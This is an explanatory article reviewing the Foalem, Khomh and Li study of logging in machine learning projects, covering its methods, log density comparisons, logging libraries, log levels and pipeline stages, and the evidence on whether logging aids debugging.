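# The study by Foalem, Khomh and Li of logging in machine learning applications

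## What did the study examine, and how was it done?

Logging is the practice of making a program record its own activity while it runs. Programmers put logging statements into the code, each of which writes a message or a value to the record. They check the record when something fails, or when they want to know how a past run went. Software engineers have studied logging in ordinary programs for years. Patrick Loic Foalem, Foutse Khomh and Heng Li (2023), in *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined logging in machine learning (ML) projects, which are built around models that learn their behaviour from data.

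The study exists in two versions. The preprint of January 2023 covers 110 open-source projects. Foalem, Khomh and Li (2024) published an article under the same title in the journal *Information and Software Technology*, which covers 502 projects and includes a survey of 31 practitioners. The samples and some of the results differ, so figures missing from one version cannot be taken from the other.

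### What a logging statement does

Foalem took one logging statement apart in the slides for *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code*, a 2026 follow-up with Da Silva and colleagues:

```
logging.info("Training accuracy {:.2f}".format(accuracy))
```

Each time the program reaches this line, it adds an entry like the following to the record:

```
2022-02-01 16:10:08 INFO Training accuracy 0.79
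```

The word `info` sets the log level, which ranks the message by importance. Python's levels, from lowest to highest, are debug (for fine detail), info, warning, error and critical, and a user can tell the program to drop everything below a chosen level. "Training accuracy" is fixed text, while 0.79 is the value of the variable `accuracy` at that moment, rounded to two decimals, and may differ in the next entry. Such a line is easy to write, but deciding where to put one is harder. Foalem notes that too many of them slow the program, fill up storage and make useful entries hard to find. With too few, there isn't enough information to diagnose a fault.

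In an ordinary program a developer writes the rules directly, and a patient reader who has the code and the input can usually work out what happened. Training a model is harder to reconstruct. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers over many passes through a set of examples. The outcome depends on those examples, on chance (the starting values are usually random, for instance) and on the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate. The same code can therefore produce different models on different runs, and the source code alone is not enough to tell which settings produced a given model. Ruiz Rodriguez, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs*, also attribute the difficulty of debugging ML applications to their dependence on data and their non-deterministic behaviour.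 In the registered report behind Foalem's slides (a research plan submitted for review before the results exist), Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2026) add that the models keep changing during a project.

Developers have two sorts of tool for recording all this. A general-purpose logging library, such as Python's own `logging` module, writes text about any kind of event. An ML-specific logging library, such as MLflow or Weights and Biases, stores metrics, settings and models from training runs, which practitioners call experiment tracking. Suppose a developer wants to record the accuracy after each pass through the data. A call to `logger.info` adds a line of text containing the number. A person can read that line easily, but comparing two hundred runs means extracting the numbers from the text. The call `mlflow.log_metrics(metrics, step=step)` instead passes MLflow a set of named numbers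 and the training step they belong to, and MLflow stores them under the run that produced them. The developer can then plot them or compare them with the numbers from another run.

Mixing the tools can leave some metrics out of the tracker. In the full paper that followed the registered report in March 2026, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2026) reproduce the code of a test function that does this. It sends the model's loss, a measure of its error, to Weights and Biases but writes its accuracy only to a text log, so nobody can compare accuracy across runs in the tracker.

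### The authors and their questions

All three authors worked at Polytechnique Montréal. Foalem was completing a doctorate there under Khomh in 2026, according to Foalem's page *About me*. Khomh is a professor of software engineering and holds a research chair in trustworthy ML software, according to *Foutse Khomh*, a biography on the website of the AI institute Mila. Li had worked on logging before, with Zhang, Tang and colleagues. Their *Studying logging practice in test code* (2022) examined about 70,000 logging statements in 21 open-source projects.

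The study's design draws heavily on earlier studies of logging in ordinary software. Yuan and colleagues examined four C and C++ projects in 2012, Chen and Jiang 21 Java projects in 2017, and Zeng and colleagues 1,444 Android projects in 2019. As far as Foalem and colleagues knew, nobody had done the same for machine learning (ML). They asked how much ML projects log and which libraries and log levels they use. They also asked where logging statements appear in the ML pipeline, which runs from data collection and processing through training and evaluation to deployment, and why developers put them there.

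### Selecting the projects for the preprint

A Python file declares the libraries it uses in import statements. Foalem and colleagues used GitHub's search interface to find 1,547 projects that import at least one of seven ML libraries: TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Scikit-Learn, Theano, MXNet or Caffe. Because some such projects are homework or tutorials, they set minimums for three signs of maturity after plotting the distribution of each. Requiring at least 100 commits (saved changes to a project) cut the list to 320, and requiring at least one star (a GitHub user's mark of interest) and two authors cut it to 110. Foalem then checked all 110 by hand to confirm that each used one of the seven libraries and that none was a fork (a copy of someone else's project).

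This is a mild filter, and the projects that passed it vary widely in size. The median project had 20 stars and 10,662 lines of code. The means are far higher, at 1,167 stars and 53,579 lines, because a few very large projects raise them; the largest had about two million lines. The authors' table of the sample lists a minimum of 42 commits, well below their own cut-off of 100, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

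### Finding the logging statements

To decide what counted as logging, Foalem, Khomh and Li collected the import statements in the 110 projects, picked out anything that looked like a logging library and read about it online. They list 12 libraries and class three as general-purpose: `logging`, Python's `warnings` module, and `rospy`, which programmers use for robots. They class the other nine, including MLflow and Weights and Biases, as ML-specific. The two categories can overlap. Their table lists TensorFlow as ML-specific, but their opening examples treat a call to `tf.logging.info`, which writes an ordinary text message from within TensorFlow, as general-purpose.

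A script then parsed every Python file into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the program that identifies each function call. Unlike a plain text search, this skips lines that a developer has commented out. The script extracted calls that matched a list of words such as `log`, `info`, `debug`, `warn`, `error` and `critical`. The list also matched unrelated calls, such as `login` and `numpy.log`, which computes a logarithm, and the authors removed these by hand. They also removed calls that only configure a logger. About 21,000 logging statements remained. For each project, they calculated log density by dividing the lines of code, excluding blanks and comments, by the number of logging statements, so a higher figure means sparser logging.

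The preprint does not count calls to `print` as logging, so a project that reports a whole training run only through `print` counts as one that does not log. In Python, `print` puts text on the screen with no level or time stamp. It is a common way to watch a model train, and many of the 27 practitioners whom Foalem and colleagues surveyed for the March 2026 paper said they encountered it often. Leaving it out is defensible, since the March paper classes the use of `print` in place of a proper library as a logging smell, a recurring flaw in logging code. But it means that the counts cover only the use of logging libraries and miss other output that developers write.

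### Labelling by hand

Counting logging statements could show only how much the projects logged and with which tools. To find the stages at which they logged, Foalem and colleagues drew a random sample of about 2,000 statements, stratified so that the projects contributed in proportion. Two authors read the code around each statement and assigned it to data collection or loading, data processing, model training, model evaluation or deployment, with a separate group for code outside the ML components. They relied on the file path (a folder called `train` strongly suggests model training), the name of the surrounding function, nearby comments and the wording of the log message. When they disagreed, the third author acted as referee. The 66 statements that could not be settled in a meeting stayed unclassified.

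The two readers reached a kappa of 0.71, which the authors describe as substantial agreement. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance. The two specialists still gave different answers at first on a fair number of statements.

The exact size of this sample is a little unclear, because Foalem, Khomh and Li also give the 66 unclassified statements as 4.50% of it, which implies a sample of roughly 1,470 rather than 2,000. They cite a formula by the statistician Taro Yamane, n = N / (1 + Ne²), where N is the number of statements to draw from, e is the margin of error and n is the sample needed at 95% confidence. With 21,000 statements and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 393, so either sample size is ample. The formula accounts only for chance in drawing statements from these 110 projects,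 not for how well the projects represent ML projects in general.

To identify the reasons for logging, Foalem and Li independently examined 380 logging statements, looking at the level, text, variables and nearby code, and brought doubtful cases to Khomh. They did not ask developers, so the reasons in the preprint are the authors' own interpretations of the code. Reading code shows what a statement records more reliably than why someone wanted it. The authors also report no kappa for this part of the work.

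### What changed in the journal version

The 2024 article uses much more data than the preprint, covering 502 projects and 86,143 logging statements. It also includes a small survey of 31 practitioners about their logging, which the preprint lacked.

Foalem and colleagues also seem to have found the projects differently. In the registered report, they describe a search that combined GitHub's interface, the Python language and imports of ML-specific logging libraries. They kept the minimums of 100 commits and two contributors but raised the minimum number of stars from one to two. In the March 2026 paper, they add that all 502 projects use at least one logging library. Many ML projects don't log. In the preprint's sample, 24 of the 110 projects had no logging statements, and when Ruiz Rodriguez and colleagues examined 371 active ML projects in Python, only 171 had a file with a statement from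 the standard `logging` module. The sample of 502 can therefore show how projects that log do so, but not how many ML projects log.

The list of libraries apparently changed as well, though both the preprint and the journal version use 12. Foalem and colleagues reused the journal version's dataset in their March 2026 paper, where they report counts for Neptune, Comet and dowel. None of these libraries is on the preprint's list.

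Even the total of 86,143 is uncertain, because the March paper links it to the 502 projects, while the wording of the registered report links it to the 444 that remained after the authors dropped archived ones. When they scanned those 444 again for the March paper, they counted 142,535 logging statements, of which 15,911 remained after they filtered out functions that only configure a logger. The totals evidently depend heavily on the rules for what counts, so it would be unwise to rely on their exact size.

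All the projects are open source, and in the registered report Foalem and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to companies' private systems. The analysis also covers only Python. In the preprint they concede that people who build ML projects in Java, C# or R may log differently, but reply that Python is the common language of the field, which is a fair but partial answer. They accept that the hand labels are subjective, which they tried to limit through double reading and discussion, and they released their scripts and data so that others can repeat the work. In the registered report they also note that the study uses a fixed list of libraries, so a newer or more specialised logging tool that is not on the list is not counted.

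## How much do machine learning projects log, and with which tools?

In the preprint, 86 of the 110 projects (78%) contained at least one logging statement, and Foalem and colleagues report an average of one statement per 290 lines of code. They compare this with earlier studies, which found one per 30 lines for C and C++, 51 for Java, 58 for C# and 479 for Android apps. By these figures, ML projects log much less than server and desktop programs but more than Android apps.

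In the preprint's abstract, Foalem, Khomh and Li write that logging is less pervasive in ML projects than in Android apps, which contradicts both their numbers and the first finding in the body. This is probably a slip, since a higher log density means sparser logging and the measure is easy to read backwards. But the finding in the body is also uncertain, because the two densities it compares, 290 and 479, are different kinds of average.

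### What the density figures measure

The Android figure comes from *Studying the characteristics of logging practices in mobile apps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It is the mean of the ratios calculated separately for each app that logs. Those ratios ranged from 11 to 22,144 lines per logging statement, so the mean depends heavily on the few apps that hardly log. For example, if one app has 1,000 lines and 100 logging statements, and another has 10,000 lines and one statement, their ratios are 10 and 10,000, and the mean is 5,005. Together, the two apps have 11,000 lines and 101 statements, or one statement per about 109 lines.

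The preprint's figure of 290 lines per logging statement seems to be pooled. The mean project had 53,579 lines, so the 110 projects had about 5.9 million. Dividing that by roughly 21,000 statements gives 281, which is close to 290 given the rounding. Pooling the Android apps in the same way could well give a figure below 290, which would reverse the ranking. Logging also appeared in a larger share of Android apps, 88.6% of 1,444, than of machine learning projects, 78%. That comparison is flawed too, because Zeng and colleagues had first removed the quarter of apps with the least Java code, many of which probably had no logging.

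Pooling the projects gives large ones a lot of weight. The biggest project in the preprint has about two million lines, a third of the total. Its effect on the average depends on how many of the logging statements it contains. If it contained none, excluding it would lower the average from 281 lines per logging statement to 185.

The C/C++ and Java figures use a different unit. In *Characterizing Logging Practices in Open-Source Software*, Yuan, Park and Zhou divided total lines of code by lines of logging code, and one logging statement can run over several lines. Their four programs had 1.1 million lines, of which 36,266 were logging code, or one in 30. But they contained only 14,771 logging statements, or one per 74 lines. Counted by statements, the preprint's projects log about a quarter as densely as the C/C++ programs, rather than a tenth.

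Chen and Jiang (2016) also divided by lines of logging code in *Characterizing logging practices in Java-based open source software projects*. Their figure of 51 is for server-side projects, one of the three groups they studied. They counted lines that only set up a logger, which Foalem and colleagues excluded. Counting only statements that write a message would give a higher number for Java too.

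A further problem is that the preprint's own calculation apparently makes logging look sparser than it is. Foalem and colleagues counted lines by running `cloc`, a tool that recognises many programming languages, over each whole project, but they looked for logging statements only in Python files. They mention no step that limits the line count to Python, so a project's C++ code or web pages would add to the line count but not to the count of logging statements.

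It's hard to tell how much this matters. The projects had 272 Python files on average, so even if every counted line were Python, the average file would have about 197 lines. That is an ordinary length for a source file, so Python may account for most of the code. A few projects could still contain a lot of C++, since these figures are only averages.

### Two more estimates for machine learning

Chen, Yao and colleagues avoided the language problem in *An Empirical Study of Logging Practice in CUDA-based Deep Learning Systems* (2025) by counting only lines in Python files. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for running such work on its graphics processors. The researchers searched GitHub for Python projects that import one of five libraries associated with CUDA, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. They kept the 392 that showed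 signs of logging code and randomly selected 33 of them. In these 33 projects, they found 1,466,769 lines and 7,561 logging statements, or one statement per 194 lines.

This is denser than the preprint's 290, as expected from a sample that excludes code in other languages and projects that don't log. Chen and colleagues also searched for Loguru and Structlog, two alternatives to Python's standard `logging` module that are not on the preprint's list. So the difference between 194 and 290 may not reflect any difference in how developers work.

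In their March 2026 paper, Foalem and colleagues give the journal version's figure as about one logging statement per 1,150 lines of code, a quarter of the density in the preprint. The lower density is odd because the journal version's sample, unlike the preprint's, contains only projects that use a logging library.

The number of logging statements per project barely changed, from about 191 in the preprint to about 172 in the journal version. If the figure of 1,150 lines of code per logging statement is pooled, the 502 projects must contain about 99 million lines, or nearly 200,000 each, compared with 54,000 in the preprint. The larger amount of code counted would then explain almost all of the drop in logging density. If 1,150 is instead a mean of separate ratios, like the Android figure, a few projects with very little logging could have raised it that high. In either case, the figure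 is not evidence that ML developers started logging less.

By all three estimates, ML projects log more sparsely than the C/C++ server programs. The highest estimate for ML projects is one logging statement per 194 lines, while the server programs have one per 74, over two and a half times as many. The size of the gap is uncertain, and whether ML projects log more or less than Android apps is unsettled.

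Servers are also a high standard for comparison. Yuan and colleagues chose them partly because logs matter so much for servers, which run for long periods and have failures that are hard to reproduce. They warned that their results might not hold for other kinds of program, such as scientific applications. A training script that a researcher runs and watches is arguably closer to a scientific application than to a web server, so some of the gap may come from the difference between kinds of program.

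For the same reason, sparse logging is weak evidence of inadequate logging. Chen and colleagues make this inference when they take their figure of 194 to show that deep learning needs denser logging. Log density measures how common logging statements are in the source code, not how many entries they write. One statement inside a training loop may write thousands of entries, while a statement in an error handler may never run. The counts also leave out `print`.

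### Libraries

In the preprint, logging statements from general-purpose libraries outnumber those from ML-specific ones by 11 to 1. Of the 21,000 statements, fewer than 2,000 come from tools such as MLflow and Weights and Biases. Foalem and colleagues point out that this is partly because general-purpose loggers are useful anywhere in a program, while ML-specific ones belong only in the ML components.

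The journal version lists MLflow, TensorBoard, Neptune and Weights and Biases as the leading ML-specific tools. TensorBoard plots metrics during training, and Neptune is another experiment tracker. The March 2026 paper has detailed counts from the same collection of projects. Of the 15,911 statements left after its filtering, 10,499 use Python's `logging` module. The other 5,412 use ML-specific libraries, mostly these seven:

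| Library | Logging statements | Functions containing them | Statements per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| dowel | 2,031 | 245 | 8.3 |
| Weights and Biases | 1,459 | 367 | 4.0 |
| MLflow | 811 | 317 | 2.6 |
| ml_logger | 369 | 126 | 2.9 |
| TensorBoard | 320 | 178 | 1.8 |
| Neptune | 240 | 137 | 1.8 |
| Comet | 108 | 85 | 1.3 |

Dowel, a small logging library for machine learning research, surprisingly has the most statements, but it appears in fewer functions than Weights and Biases or MLflow. The way developers use it helps explain this. Foalem and colleagues reproduce a function that reports training statistics to dowel through eight separate calls, each recording one value. With Weights and Biases, a developer could put all eight values into a single call. The journal version's four leading tools are all in the top five when tools are ranked by the number of functions they appear in.

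General-purpose logging is only about twice as common as ML-specific logging in these data, compared with 11 times as common in the preprint. The authors apparently searched for imports of ML-specific logging libraries, which would turn up more projects that use them. The filter is a less likely cause of the difference. It removed almost nine in ten of the extracted statements, but the files were split similarly before filtering: 12,820 used only general-purpose libraries, 6,431 used only ML-specific ones and 524 used both.

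Chen and colleagues also found that general-purpose logging dominates. They sampled statements for closer reading from 845 general-purpose and 428 ML-specific ones, again about 2 to 1, though these are only 1,273 of their 7,561 statements.

### Log levels

More than half of the logging statements studied in the preprint are at the info or warning level. Foalem and colleagues attribute this to developers using info to record settings and progress, and warnings to flag inconsistencies in the data. The preprint also covers Python's `warnings` module, which library writers use to tell other programmers, for instance, that a function will soon be removed. Calls to this module presumably count as warnings, so including it may have raised the share of warnings.

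In the March 2026 data, 6,625 of the 10,499 general-purpose statements (63%) use the info level, followed by warning (1,471), debug (1,315) and error (895). Python's `logging` module discards messages below the warning level unless the developer changes the setting, so info messages don't appear by default.

Zeng and colleagues found that more than half of the logging statements in the Android apps they studied were at the debug or error level, and inferred that developers mainly use logs to find faults and record errors. Foalem, Khomh and Li emphasize the contrast with ML projects, which fits the idea that ML developers log to follow a long process as well as to catch failures. But a statement's level is only a rough guide to its purpose. Zeng and colleagues found that the levels in Android apps were inconsistent with the developers' reasons for logging 35.4% of the time.

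### Do developers know about the specialised tools?

In the preprint, Foalem and colleagues cautiously suggest that the 11-to-1 ratio may mean ML developers don't know the specialised libraries exist, and so log less well than they could. As evidence, they show code that sends a model's loss and accuracy to a text logger instead of a tracker. No doubt some developers haven't heard of these tools, but a count of logging statements is weak evidence for the suggestion.

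Counting logging statements can understate the use of specialised tools, because one call can record several metrics. Suppose two developers each record eight metrics. The first writes eight calls to `logger.info`, and the second passes all eight values to one call to `wandb.log`. The count is then eight general-purpose statements to one specialised statement, although both developers recorded the same amount and half of them used a tracker. Foalem, Khomh and Li list the ability to log many metrics at once among the advantages of the specialised libraries.

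Developers may also know about a tracker and choose not to use it. Python's `logging` module comes with the language, needs no account with an outside service and works for any kind of message. Library developers have another reason to avoid a tracker, since their users may already have one.

Chen and colleagues found that 64% of their projects used both general-purpose and ML-specific logging libraries. They see the two kinds as complementary, with general-purpose logging used for errors and program flow, and ML-specific logging for information such as hyperparameters and training progress. In the March 2026 paper, fewer than 3% of files import both kinds, which is compatible with this view. Developers who use both seem to keep them mostly in different parts of the code. In the slides about the journal version, Foalem and colleagues also describe ML projects as combining the two.

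The 64% comes from only 33 projects, so its margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Chen and colleagues also define "specialised" broadly. Their list includes the logger in Accelerate, a library for training on several processors at once, and that logger is a thin layer over Python's own `logging` module. A project could therefore fall into the "both" group without using an experiment tracker.

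Chen and colleagues also object that, in the journal version, Foalem, Khomh and Li studied only projects that use specialised logging libraries and left out those that use only general-purpose logging. The search described in the registered report supports this objection.

If the criticism is right, the journal version's code sample cannot show whether developers know about the specialised tools, because the search would have excluded projects whose developers had never heard of them. The search would also make general-purpose logging look less dominant than it is across ML projects. The criticism does not apply to the preprint, which used a search for ML libraries, not logging libraries. Its ratio of 11 to 1 is therefore the better estimate of the balance of logging statements in ML projects generally, though it is weak evidence of what their developers know.

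## What do developers record, and at which stage?

In the preprint's hand-labelled sample, 35.83% of the logging statements belong to model training, more than twice the share of any other stage. Deployment has the least, at 3.66%. Another 19.51% are outside the ML components, such as a warning in a project's web code about the wrong type of request. Chen and colleagues sorted statements from their 33 deep learning projects similarly, but used finer stages and reported results separately for the two kinds of library. The table gives percentages of statements, and a dash marks a category the researchers did not use.

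| Stage | Foalem and colleagues, preprint | Chen and colleagues, all | General-purpose only | ML-specific only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 35.83 | 37.2 | 25.4 | 50.2 |
| Data processing | 15.84 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Data collection or loading | 14.47 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Model evaluation | 6.20 | 14.3 | 10.4 | 18.6 |
| Model deployment | 3.66 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring of a deployed model | – | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
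| Model loading | – | 14.8 | 21.7 | 7.0 |
| Model configuration | – | 9.3 | 11.7 | 6.55 |
| Model saving | – | 6.4 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Outside ML components | 19.51 | – | – | – |
| Unclassified | 4.50 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Chen and colleagues also had categories for fine-tuning a model and saving data, with 0.4% each. According to Foalem and colleagues' slides, training again has the largest share in the journal version and deployment has the smallest.

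Training has the largest share of logging statements, 35.83%, which Foalem and colleagues describe as the majority in the preprint. Among the statements they assigned to one of the five stages, training has 47%, which is still less than half, and the two data stages together have 40%. Developers therefore write nearly as many logging statements about preparing data as about training.

### How far to trust the labels

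The two readers could not go by the file path alone. In one file, they assigned four statements to training and five to evaluation.

The two readers' kappa of 0.71 implies that they agreed on roughly 77% of statements and differed at first on almost a quarter. This estimate assumes that both used the labels in about the final proportions, in which case chance alone would make them agree on 22%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 78% on which they also agreed, so their overall agreement was about 0.22 + 0.71 × 0.78. Training would still have the largest share even if a good many statements were mislabelled. The deployment figure is less reliable because it is based on about 54 statements if the sample was near 1,470, or 73 if it was 2,000.

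Chen and colleagues report higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.89 for general-purpose statements and 0.93 for ML-specific ones. Their two readers first labelled 100 statements and used them to agree on a written scheme. They then labelled the rest and went over the first 100 again. Agreeing on a scheme first is good practice, but the readers had worked through those 100 statements together, which may have raised the kappas somewhat.

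Some of the differences between the two studies probably come from how they define their categories. Foalem and colleagues give the message "loading model from" as an example of data collection or loading, while Chen and colleagues count model loading separately. Chen and colleagues' figures for data loading and model loading add up to 17.7%, fairly close to the preprint's 14.47%. The apparent fivefold gap in data loading may therefore be largely due to how each study classified such messages.

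The overall figures from Chen and colleagues also give ML-specific statements too much weight, because they pool a sample of 265 of the 845 general-purpose statements with a sample of 203 of the 428 ML-specific ones. Weighting the two groups by their actual numbers leaves training's rank unchanged, but lowers its share from 37.2% to about 34% and raises deployment's from 1.5% to 1.8%.

Over two thirds of the logging statements from ML-specific libraries are in training or evaluation, where developers have metrics to compare. Statements from general-purpose libraries are spread more widely, with many in code that loads a model, configures it or processes data. This fits the view that the two kinds of library complement each other.

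The share of statements in training therefore also depends on the mix of tools in a sample. If general-purpose statements outnumbered ML-specific ones by 11 to 1, as in the preprint, about 27% of all statements would be in training at the rates Chen and colleagues reported. The preprint's figure is nine percentage points higher. Foalem, Khomh and Li may have defined training more broadly, since they include hyperparameter tuning and model selection in it, or the projects they studied may log more during training.

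### What the statements contain

For the reasons behind logging, Foalem and colleagues sorted 380 statements into data management, model management and configuration management.

Data management runs from collecting data to feeding it into training. Developers record when a step starts, finishes or fails, which file or camera the data came from, and what format it is in. When a dataset is too large for one processor, they log the batch size and memory use. When data arrives continuously, they log changes to the names and types of its fields (its schema). During processing, they record missing values, missing labels, and statistics such as the mean and standard deviation.

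Foalem, Khomh and Li define model management to include importing a model, splitting a large one across several processors, training, evaluation, validation and deployment. Developers record the most varied information during training: hyperparameters, loss and accuracy, elapsed time, memory use and model size. During evaluation, they also log which model has done best so far and how long a prediction takes.

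For configuration management, developers log details of the run's environment, such as library versions and the number of available GPUs. Foalem, Khomh and Li treat this as a secondary reason for logging, because its purpose is to make sure the data and model work can run properly.

Foalem, Khomh and Li give no counts for the three groups, so readers can't check against numbers their conclusion that data and model management are the main reasons for logging. The groups also describe what a message is about more than why a developer wrote it. For example, a line that records the learning rate could help someone repeat the run, compare it with another or check that the program read its settings file correctly.

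Chen and colleagues tried to identify the purpose of each logging statement more directly, and allowed a statement to have several. The most common purpose was monitoring, at 22.4%, followed by information about the model, at 18.1%. "Monitoring" here mostly means following a training run through its loss, learning rate and accuracy, not watching a model in use. It accounts for 30.5% of the purposes of ML-specific statements and 11.6% of those of general-purpose ones. Validation, which includes checking that settings and data are correct, is more common in general-purpose statements, at 23.7% of purposes compared with 8.1% in ML-specific ones. Only 2.0% of all purposes were to debug a specific problem, though many of the other messages could help with debugging.

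The best available count of recorded values comes from Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*. They labelled 340 logging statements from 85 projects that showed some concern for matters such as privacy, fairness or explainability. Of these, 14.1% recorded hyperparameters, 5.0% performance metrics and 4.4% the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns. Another 73.2% recorded no metric and were mostly debugging messages or general information.

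That figure is high, given that 90 of the 340 statements came from ML-specific tools. The typical logging statement in these projects apparently records an event rather than measuring the model. However, the projects are an unusual group, and metrics could make up a much larger share of the log output than of the logging statements in the source code, because statements inside a training loop run so often.

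### A training run, stage by stage

Suppose a developer trains a model to spot diseased leaves in photographs. The run might leave these entries, which are invented but mostly follow the wording of statements that Foalem and colleagues found in real projects:

```
INFO     PyTorch version: 2.1.0, GPUs: 2
WARNING  Corrupted record: leaf_0417.jpg
INFO     Done loading the dataset: 7,999 images
WARNING  212 images without a label, skipped
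INFO     learning rate 0.01, batch size 32, seed 7
INFO     Epoch 12: training loss 0.21, validation loss 0.38
INFO     Epoch 30: training loss 0.04, validation loss 0.52
INFO     Final test accuracy = 91.3% (N=800)
INFO     Converting model, precision = fp16
INFO     Inference time: 0.04 s
```

The first line describes the environment. If a colleague repeats the run and gets a different result, the developer can check whether both runs used the same version of PyTorch.

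The next two lines come from data loading and show whether the program read all the files. It lost one photograph out of 8,000, which hardly matters. The warning from data processing is more worrying. It records that the model never saw 212 images, but not which ones, so the developer can't tell whether most of them showed the same disease. Such missing context is one of the flaws in logging code that Foalem and colleagues catalogued in 2026.

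Three lines come from training. The first records the settings needed to repeat the run, including the seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. The developer can use the other two to judge when training should have stopped. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the validation loss measures the error on images kept out of training. Between epochs 12 and 30, the training loss fell while the validation loss rose, a sign that the model was overfitting, or memorising its examples.

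The evaluation line helps the developer judge later whether a new model is better. It includes the number of test images ("N=800"), which is needed to calculate the margin of error. With 800 images, an accuracy of 91.3% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a score of 92% from the next model would not be enough to show that it is better.

The last two lines are from deployment. "fp16" means that the converted model stores numbers in 16 bits instead of the more common 32, which makes it smaller and faster but rounds numbers more coarsely. If the app's answer differs slightly from the one the model gave in testing, this rounding may be the cause. The inference time helps show whether the model is responsible when users complain that the app is slow.

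None of these entries would help the developer notice if the app's users photographed their leaves in worse light than the people who collected the training images. The model could then make more wrong predictions while still running quickly and without software errors. Foalem and colleagues list this kind of change in the incoming data, called data drift, among the reasons why logging matters for ML systems. To detect it, the developer would have to record something about the new photographs or the predictions, and preferably check some of the predictions against the correct answers.

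### Is the low share for deployment a gap?

Chen and colleagues see the 0.7% for monitoring as a potential gap in practice, and suggest that developers may need better logging as more models go into production. The logging statements give this view some support. In the preprint, most of the deployment examples from Foalem and colleagues are about converting a model into a faster format. One records how long predictions took, but none records whether the predictions were any good. For monitoring, Chen and colleagues give the example "Starting wandb.", a message that shows only that the Weights and Biases tracker is starting. That line doesn't seem to monitor a deployed model, so even 0.7%, about three statements, may be too high.

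But deployment's small share of logging statements may just mean that the projects contain little deployment code. Foalem and colleagues partly attribute training's lead to its producing more code than the other stages. They don't report the lines of code at each stage, so we can't tell whether developers log less densely in deployment code or just have less of it.

Public repositories are also a poor place to look for models in everyday use. *The Product Beyond the Model* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) searched GitHub for finished ML products made for end users, excluding libraries, research code, demonstrations and coursework. It started with 430,902 candidate repositories and identified 262 products. Only one of the top 500 results for the search "machine learning" was such a product. The search was not exhaustive and left out tools for software developers, but it suggests that a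 sample of ordinary ML repositories will contain few deployed systems. The preprint's mild filter for maturity would do little to change this, since a research project can easily pass it.

When a project includes a working product, the code that receives a user's request and returns an answer is often ordinary web code, so Foalem and colleagues would put its production logging outside the ML components. A cloud service or web server can also record requests without a logging statement in the project's own code.

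A count of logging statements also doesn't show how many log entries each statement produces. In the leaf example, a statement that reports the loss after each epoch produces 50 entries in a run of 50 epochs. If the finished app handles 10,000 photographs a day, the single statement that records inference time produces 10,000 entries a day. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in vLLM, software for running large language models. Two logging statements recorded complete incoming requests even when a user had turned request logging off, and a developer eventually removed both. A count by stage would have included them as just two statements, although they could have filled most of the log on a busy server.

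None of this shows that developers log the right things once a model is in use. The study by Nahar and colleagues is better evidence on that question than either set of percentages. They examined 30 of their 262 products in detail and found that only one, a program for investment research, monitored its model in any way. The other 29 collected no usage data. These are finished products, so a shortage of deployed software in the sample can't explain the result.

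The rarity of monitoring may still have more to do with open source than with machine learning. Twenty of the 30 applications are mobile or desktop applications, which often run on the user's own device, and their developers may have no central server to send data to. Nahar and colleagues suspect that this lack of shared infrastructure, along with a concern for privacy in open-source projects, helps explain why monitoring is so rare. A company that runs its model on its own servers has fewer of these obstacles, and its monitoring code is usually private.

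The low share for deployment therefore mostly reflects what people put in public repositories and doesn't measure how well they monitor their models. The gap looks real for open-source products, given the figure of one product in 30. Finding out whether it exists in companies' systems would require access to their production code and its logs, which neither Foalem and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues had.

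## Would better logging make these systems easier to debug and audit?

In the preprint, Foalem and colleagues call for more ML-specific libraries that record experiments automatically. They say such libraries help developers track every experiment and plot the results to see whether a model is improving. In the registered report, they add that training involves chance and depends on the dataset, so developers need specialised records to make their results reproducible. If that is right, improving these tools and using them more widely should make ML systems easier to debug.

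The need for some record is hard to dispute, but developers can also keep one without logging statements. For example, a settings file saved with each version of the code records the learning rate just as well, but a count of logging statements would not include it.

Foalem, Khomh and Li measured which logging statements exist and where, but they did not test whether better logging helps in practice, such as whether projects that log more have fewer faults or fix them sooner. In the abstract of the journal version, they leave the effect on the quality and trustworthiness of ML software to later work. A direct test would be to give two groups of developers the same broken training run, one group with a full tracker record and the other with only a text log, and measure how long each group takes to find the fault.

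The call for more libraries also fits badly with Foalem, Khomh and Li's suggestion that developers may not know the existing ones. If that is the problem, another library won't solve it, though teaching might. For the March 2026 paper, Foalem and colleagues reviewed public course materials on ML systems from several universities, including Stanford and MIT, and found that very few cover experiment tracking or logging.

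The evidence that logging speeds up debugging is thinner than some of the literature suggests. *An Empirical Study on Logging Evolution On Stack Overflow* (2026), which examined 216,094 questions from the programmers' help site, states that effective logging "has been proven to reduce debugging time". It cites a literature review and an earlier study of developers' opinions led by Heng Li, a co-author of the machine learning study.

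### Benefits and costs, according to developers

For that earlier study, *A Qualitative Study of the Benefits and Costs of Logging*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2020) emailed 1,398 developers with logging experience in Apache open-source projects and received 66 replies. They also read 223 reports of logging problems in three large projects (Hadoop Common, Hive and Kafka). Of the 66 developers, 28 mentioned diagnosing failures in released software as a benefit, but only five mentioned auditing. The developers were drawing on their own experience, so their belief that logs help with debugging deserves some weight, but Li and colleagues did not measure how much time logs save.

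The developers also described many costs:

| Cost of logging | Survey replies (of 66) | Problem reports (of 223) |
|---|---|---|
| Slower program | 44 | 10 |
| Noise that hides important entries | 40 | 38 |
| Storage | 27 | 11 |
| Writing and maintaining logging code | 13 | 30 |
| Confused users | 8 | 88 |
| Exposed sensitive information | 2 | 9 |

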